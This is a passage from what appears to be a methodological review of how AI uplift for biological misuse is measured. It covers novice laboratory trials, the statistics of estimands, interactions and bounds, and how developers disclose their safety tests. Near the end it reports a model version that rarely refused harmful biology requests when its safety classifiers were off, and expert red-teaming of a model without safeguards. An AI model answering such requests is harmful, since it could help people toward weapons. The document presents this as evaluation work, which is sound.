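| Manual techniques, such as handling liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Some argue that basic skills are easy to acquire because training materials are widely available, people become competent within weeks, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Amateurs also work in community laboratories and at home.

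These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but not that they can learn it quickly or alone. Most students have teachers, and people who find the work too difficult may drop out. The authors estimated the learning times in the table based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

The Active Site trial is a better test, since its participants had no teacher. Most people in the comparison arm succeeded at liquid handling and cell culture within eight weeks, which supports the claim that people can learn basic techniques in weeks. But few succeeded at virus production or at all three core tasks, so learning basic techniques didn't bring most of them close to completing the whole set.

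Critics can accept that basic skills are easy to learn and still argue that a real project needs more. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's historical cases, organisations were trying to make a whole programme work, and their people had to adapt procedures, deal with unexpected failures and pass on what they learned. Diagnosing a failed virology experiment can also require skills near the bottom of the table. Jia and colleagues agree that expert judgement is a barrier that can take years to overcome.

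The remaining disagreement is about whether a harmful project requires such judgement. Jia and colleagues say the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. Neither Active Site's results nor the historical cases can settle this. Active Site's participants performed separate tasks with harmless materials. The historical cases are few and predate chatbots, and a programme can fail for many reasons besides a lack of know-how.

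The essay and the reanalysis support each other but are not fully independent, since both come from SecureBio and Nelly Mak is an author of both. The essay is about what people can learn without AI, which also matters for uplift. If novices can learn bench skills in weeks by themselves, AI can add less to those skills, and a project's overall risk could be high even if the uplift from AI were small.

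### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a much smaller test of whether AI can help people with bench work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees without laboratory experience who had three days to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

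On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. Five of the six failures came on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria to the right stage and then start protein production.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Passed day 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Passed day 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

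If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least this much by chance about a quarter of the time. Second attempts raised the AI group's total to four, but they add little clarity because the paper gives the comparison group's total as three while describing only two successes.

Experts also helped participants who were stuck, sometimes by helping them write a better prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. Because people without AI could complete most of the Los Alamos task with this help, Romero-Severson and colleagues consider the task poorly suited to detecting uplift. They suggest making such a task harder with less time, incomplete supplies or mislabelled samples. The measured uplift would then depend partly on which obstacles the researchers chose.

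The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people used the AI. In early versions of the study, volunteers found it distracting to talk to ChatGPT and show it video, and mostly relied on text, even though speech and video might seem a good way to convey physical skill. ChatGPT's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. This problem seemed to disappear with o1, but o1's long answers slowed people down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, notes that a confident mistake at the bench can waste hours and may lead people to improvise unsafely.

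These mistakes are hard to classify as either a lack of tacit knowledge or bad advice, because an experienced person would have known how the machine worked, or at least ignored the instruction, and a better model would not have given it. As in the DNA-assembly task, a novice's lack of experience did the most damage when the AI was wrong.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing a procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. Active Site did this between tasks, by supplying finished DNA for virus production, but not within the DNA-assembly task. A future trial could give a random half of each arm the correct pieces of DNA and a workable method, and let the other half choose their own. Results from the supplied group would show how many novices can do the bench work, with and without AI, and the difference between the two groups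 would show how much the choice of pieces and method holds people back.

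## Reporting uplift with its conditions

A claim that an AI system "doubles success" means little unless readers know who attempted the task, what equipment they had and how much time they were given. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study estimates its estimand. In an uplift study, the estimand has seven parts: the people, their access to AI, the comparison, the materials, the help from other people, the time and the outcome. An uplift figure stated with these parts is a conditional estimate.

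### The Active Site result in one sentence

Written as a conditional estimate, the trial's main result looks like this:

> The participants were 153 Boston-area adults with four hours of training in using LLMs and at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked without human help in a stocked laboratory for up to 156 hours over eight weeks. One group was offered leading mid-2025 chatbots as well as the internet, and the other was offered the internet with AI tools blocked. In the chatbot group, 5.2% succeeded at all three core tasks, which were attempted separately, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the risk difference was −1.4 percentage points (about −10 to +7).

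The word "offered" is there because Hong and colleagues counted everyone in the AI arm, including people who hardly used the chatbots. Drug researchers also have to choose whether to count patients who stop taking a drug. Under international guidance from 2019, they should decide this before the trial, as part of defining the estimand (the effect the trial is meant to estimate). Without the words "attempted separately", a reader could mistake 5.2% for the share of people who could finish a whole project.

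The sentence should also give the date of the models. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users do with an AI now and how well they would do a few years after its release, when they have had more practice. The result in the sentence applies only to users in 2025. The same researcher warned that researchers have to choose one route to a harmful goal to study anything at all, so a lack of uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

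The same data can also yield estimates for several estimands. For example, Active Site's cell culture data give one estimate for everyone assigned to an arm and another for those who attended regularly.

### Results stage by stage

A single success rate hides where people failed. Researchers can instead report how many people in each arm reached and passed each stage, and several of those who spoke to Paskov and colleagues recommended measuring sub-tasks for this reason. In the Active Site trial, cell culture and virus production form a sequence of this kind, and the published success rates imply these counts:

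| | AI arm | Comparison arm | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 77 | 76 | – |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 |
| Succeeded at virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 |
| Virus production, among those who had succeeded at cell culture | 26% | 21% | 1.23 |

The two middle rows use everyone assigned as the denominator, so they compare randomized groups. The last row counts only the people who got through cell culture, 53 in the AI arm and 42 in the comparison arm. The 53 may include some who would have failed without AI, while the 42 got through without it. The ratio of 1.23 may therefore reflect both the AI's effect on virus production and a difference between the people who attempted it.

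We can calculate how misleading the 1.23 could be by assuming that AI kept nobody from succeeding at cell culture. About 43 of the 53 would then have succeeded without AI, and the other ten succeeded because of it. If none of those ten went on to produce the virus, all 14 successes came from the 43, a rate of 33%, which is 1.5 times the comparison arm's 21%. If all ten produced it, only four of the 43 did, a rate of 9%, and the ratio is about 0.4. So among people who could manage cell culture without AI, AI could have raised the success rate at virus production by half or cut it by more than half, even before allowing for chance.

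A study can avoid the problem by randomizing people again at the later stage. Everyone who succeeded at cell culture would get a new random assignment to AI or no AI before starting virus production. That comparison would be fair, though it would apply only to people who get that far. A study can instead give every participant the product of the earlier stage, as Active Site did with the finished DNA, so that everyone in each arm can attempt the later stage.

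### Randomizing a second input

Stage-by-stage results show where people fail but not whether another input would have changed the AI's effect. The most direct way to find out is a factorial trial, which randomizes the AI and a second input at the same time. With training as the second input, there are four groups: neither, AI only, training only and both. Suppose they succeed at these rates:

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
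|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Training | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

The average gain from AI is 10 points. A trial that trained everyone would have measured a gain of 15 points, and a trial that trained nobody would have measured 5. The difference between these two gains, called the interaction, is also 10 points, and it shows that AI and training are complements.

Interactions are hard to measure because each of the two gains has its own random error, and subtracting one gain from the other keeps both errors at full size, while averaging them halves their sum. If N people are split equally between the four groups and σ² is the variance of the outcome within a group, then

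variance of the average gain = 4σ²/N

variance of the interaction = 16σ²/N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average gain, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people. For the rates in the table, an 80% chance of detecting the effect would require about 730 people in total for the average gain and about 2,900 for the interaction. Detecting an interaction half as large would take nearly 12,000.

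Few uplift studies come near these numbers. Only three of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants. At Active Site's average cost per participant, a trial with 2,900 people would cost about $36 million. The true figure would be lower, since Righetti reports in his essay for METR that most of the costs were fixed. He adds that once a team has recruited participants, giving them another AI model is straightforward. That is true logistically, but each new arm still needs enough participants of its own to produce statistically reliable results.

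A small factorial trial can still be worth running. It estimates the average gain from AI as precisely as a two-arm trial of the same size, so adding the second input requires no extra participants. It can also detect a very large interaction. If AI added nothing for people without materials and 30 points for people with them, about 320 participants would be enough. Large interactions are most plausible when lacking the second input stops most people, so researchers should choose an input they suspect has this effect, such as materials or bench skill.

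### Carrying an estimate over to other people

Sometimes the interaction is already in the data, because participants differed in some characteristic before the trial began. Researchers can then estimate the effect in a population with a different mix of people. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is valid. In the simplest case the formula is

P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P\*(z)

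Here y is success and z is the characteristic, such as having taken a laboratory course. do(x) means that someone sets x, the access to AI, as in random assignment, instead of observing who already has it. P refers to the trial and P\* to the other population. The formula averages the trial's success rates for each kind of person, weighted by that kind's share of the other population.

Suppose half of a trial's participants have taken a laboratory course, but only 10% of the people a government is concerned about have done so:

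| | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a course | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 10 points |
| No course | 10% | 30% | 3 | 20 points |
| Average in the trial (half and half) | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 15 points |
| Average in the other population (10% and 90%) | 14% | 33% | 2.4 | 19 points |

The trial's average understates the effect in the other population because too many of its participants had already taken a course.

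The calculation is valid only if z includes everything that both differs between the populations and changes the result. If the trial's participants were also more patient than other people, and patience affects success, reweighting by courses alone gives the wrong answer. This form of the calculation also requires that AI access can't change z, which rules out attendance and the number of prompts a person writes. Active Site's end-of-study reasoning score is doubtful for a similar reason.

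Reweighting also reduces precision. In the example, people without a course count nine times as much as people with one, so 100 participants give about as much information as 61 equally weighted ones. If only 10% of a trial's participants had taken a course and the other population consisted mostly of people who had, 100 participants would give about as much information as 12.

Researchers cannot reweight a study's results across values of z if every participant had the same z. All of Active Site's participants had a stocked laboratory, so the trial does not provide the success rate that the formula needs for people without one. It also provides none for trained biologists, whom it excluded, or for people who could ask a colleague for help. Researchers could reweight the results to a population with fewer biology students, since about half of the participants came from biological fields.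 Active Site recorded when participants succeeded, so its data also give results for any deadline shorter than eight weeks, but not for a longer one.

### Bounds for an untested stage

When a study leaves out a stage, it may still be possible to put limits on the true risk ratio. In the three-stage example, the study that supplied materials found a risk ratio of 1.8. Without AI, people obtain materials 20% of the time. If AI does no harm at that stage, their chance with AI is between 20% and 100%, so the ratio for the stage is between 1 and 5. Multiplying this range by the measured ratio gives a true ratio between 1.8 and 9.

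In general, if R is the measured ratio and p is the chance of passing the untested stage without AI, then

R ≤ true ratio ≤ R ÷ p

| Chance of passing the untested stage without AI | Largest possible ratio for that stage | Range for the whole project if R = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.8 to 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.8 to 9 |
| 5% | 20 | 1.8 to 36 |

Studies of misuse tend to leave out the stages at which almost everybody fails, because those stages are dangerous or expensive to test. Without them, uplift on the whole task could be almost anything, whereas leaving out an easy stage changes the estimate little.

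The lower bound assumes that AI doesn't make people less likely to get through the untested stage. If a chatbot could send people after the wrong equipment, the lower bound falls to zero. Both bounds also assume that people who get through the untested stage benefit from AI at the other stages as much as the study's participants did. If a separate study showed that AI at most doubles people's chance of obtaining materials, the range would narrow to between 1.8 and 3.6.

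Random error further widens the range of possible true ratios. If a fifth of novices could obtain a laboratory without AI, Active Site's ratio of 0.79 would be consistent with a true ratio from 0.79 to about 4. Using the ends of its confidence interval would extend that range to between 0.24 and 13.

The trial provides little information about how many times more likely AI makes success, but it does limit how many novices could succeed with mid-2025 models and eight weeks of work. Even if AI got every such novice a laboratory, no more than about 5% would complete the three core tasks, based on the success rate in the trial's AI arm, or about 13% based on the upper end of that rate's confidence interval.

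### Current proposals

Some of these ideas appear in proposals for common standards. The people whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 wanted researchers to state which older tools or ways of working the AI displaces. They also suggested standard comparison conditions for common settings such as academic research, and shared libraries of tasks. If two studies that used these reported different uplift, fewer differences in their setup could explain it. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers might settle on tasks that are easy to measure instead of tasks that matter.

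These suggestions are informed opinion and mostly untested. Of the 53 experts invited, 16 took part, and only one worked for an AI company. RAND also published the study in a working paper series, as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and notes that papers in the series may not have been formally peer reviewed.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, goes further and sets out 33 requirements. One of its principles is that a study should define the people, tasks and settings to which its result applies. Another is that the strength of a causal claim should depend on how far others can check it. The guidelines distinguish four levels of checking. At the lowest, researchers disclose what they did. At the second, they share their data and materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that the disclosures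 are true and complete. At the fourth, other people repeat the analysis or the study to see whether they get the same findings.

The guidelines also set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Neither of Active Site's cell culture results is close to that threshold (P = 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for regular attenders). A stricter threshold reduces false positives but also produces more null results. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at 0.05 has only about a 50% chance at 0.005, and restoring the 80% takes about 70% more participants. In a study of misuse, missing a real effect can do more harm than a false positive. Anyone who adopts the stricter threshold therefore has more reason to report the confidence interval, so that readers don't take a failure to reach 0.005 as evidence of safety.

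Gupta and colleagues focused more on the decision that follows. Their July 2026 framework asks researchers to fix in advance who may take part, which threats the study covers and what result counts as material uplift. In their own study they also fixed the scenario, the goal and the imagined attacker's budget, which was $7,500 in three subjects and $75,000 in the fourth. Graders then judged every plan in a subject against the same resources.

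Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the improvement on some measure was statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures, and was at least 10% of that measure's range, or about one point on an 11-point scale. Both requirements had to hold for help with drafting and for help with revising. They rightly treat the effects of these two kinds of help as separate estimands, because in at least one subject the two showed significant changes in opposite directions.

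The estimate for revising has a flaw in one of the seven parts, time. People who revised their plans with the model on the second day were compared with themselves on the first day, and no group spent a second day revising without the model. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from another day's work, or from returning to the plan after a night's sleep. The estimate for drafting doesn't have this problem, and the rule requires both estimates, so the extra day alone could not have produced a finding of material uplift.

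The double requirement can also hide uplift, because a model that helped only with revising would be rated "no material uplift". Reporting the two estimates beside the verdict, as Gupta and colleagues did, lets readers spot such a case.

### What developers disclose

Human uplift trials have been rare in system cards, where AI developers publish most of their safety tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one. (It lists none for OpenAI, which had published its study of GPT-4 a year and a half earlier, so the count presumably covers recent models.)

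The institute's summary of Anthropic's planning trial with novices includes much of the estimand: how Anthropic recruited the participants, how long they had, what each group could use and who graded the plans. But one researcher complained to Paskov and colleagues that model cards often leave the most basic conditions unclear, asking, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

Anthropic has continued to run such trials, and its card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 lists two, one of them on creative biology. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore concerned whether the model could replace expert researchers or speed them up. Because this changes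 both the people and the outcome in the estimand, results from earlier trials with novices can't be used to answer the new question. The reviewers urge Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants and to commission independent ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, includes a test with unusually clear conditions. Turner (2026) quotes the description in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify three harmless organisms and check the results, which would have taken weeks of real work. The model received no guidance once a run had started, and the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so materials were plentiful.

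But the test had no human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no threshold yet for concerning uplift on this test.

Safeguards are the condition that most often needs stating, because they can change while the model's name stays the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the settings it tested and the dates. SecureBio got access on 26 October and updated versions on 6 November. With the separate safety classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused one set of harmful requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards refused them throughout. Two uplift trials held two weeks apart could therefore have given participants very different help from "GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers".

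The size of such an effect is visible in a benchmark that OpenAI ran on two products with identical underlying models. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, is GPT-6 Astra with a different limit on what it will answer. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, they scored:

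| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Questions answered correctly | 63.3% | 78.3% |

The verdict can also depend on how refusals are scored. OpenAI's indicative threshold for high capability on this test is 80%. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 78.3%, or 85.0% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI counts them that way to estimate what the model might know but decline to say. A reader given only the verdict couldn't tell that it depended on this choice.

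Infobae also reports that OpenAI lowered one of GPT-6 Astra's published biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model could search the web during the test and the models it was compared with could not. The error was small, but readers could not have found it from the score. They would have seen it if the table had stated whether each model had web access.

### Secrecy, selective reading and the need for one answer

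The usual reason for leaving conditions out is security. Most of the seven parts are harmless to publish, since knowing that participants had two days and an internet connection doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Stage-by-stage results are more sensitive, because an attacker could use a table showing which step stopped most people, and how much AI helped with it, to decide where to concentrate.

Paskov and colleagues describe the choice as how much detail to share and with whom, rather than whether to be open or secretive. One of their interviewees proposed that expert advisory boards judge which details are dangerous. Researchers could then give full results to vetted readers and a summary to everyone else. The public would still have to trust those readers, but independent confirmation, the third of the guidelines' four levels, gives people some reason to do so.

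OpenAI did something similar with an exercise on new biological threats. It invited two pandemic specialists to probe a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, then withheld their findings but published their overall judgement that the model was weak in this area. In the passages that Turner quotes, OpenAI also states who took part, which version they used and that they kept their prompts simple to imitate someone without expertise. These details let readers see that the judgement rests on two people and no comparison group, without revealing the findings.

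A long list of conditions can also mislead, because it gives people more results to choose from. If researchers test 20 independent subgroups or settings in which AI makes no difference, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold is 64%. Readers can also quote accurately but selectively. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous can cite Active Site's regular attenders, and someone who thinks it is harmless can cite the risk ratio of 0.79.

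Researchers can avoid choosing among results afterward by naming one main estimand before collecting data, as Active Site did, and reporting everything else as exploratory. Publishing fewer conditions would not help, because the researchers could still choose among the results without anyone else knowing. Reporting a condition that the study held fixed, unlike one it compared, adds no result to choose from. Stating that every participant had a stocked laboratory, for example, rules out some misleading uses of the existing result.

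The most practical objection to reporting uplift with its conditions comes from the people who use the results. A developer has to release a model or hold it back, and can't base that decision on seven conditions and a confidence interval without some rule for reducing them. Righetti observes that policymakers want clean yes-or-no answers, which scientific evidence seldom provides. In the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 in biology and chemistry is a single word, "High".

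Such a rule can allow three answers. If the whole confidence interval is above a threshold set in advance, the answer is yes. If the whole interval is below the threshold, the answer is no, and otherwise the study can't tell. Gupta and colleagues' rule has only two outcomes, so it has no way to give the third answer. For Active Site's main result, the three-way rule gives different answers on the two scales:

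| Threshold for concern | Active Site's interval | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio of 1.5 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Can't tell |
| Risk difference of 10 percentage points | About −10 to +7 | No |

The difference in percentage points better shows how many more novices would succeed in a laboratory like Active Site's, while the ratio is better for estimating the effect on a longer project. A decision-maker who wants one answer therefore has to say beforehand which of these questions they want answered and how large an effect would change the decision.
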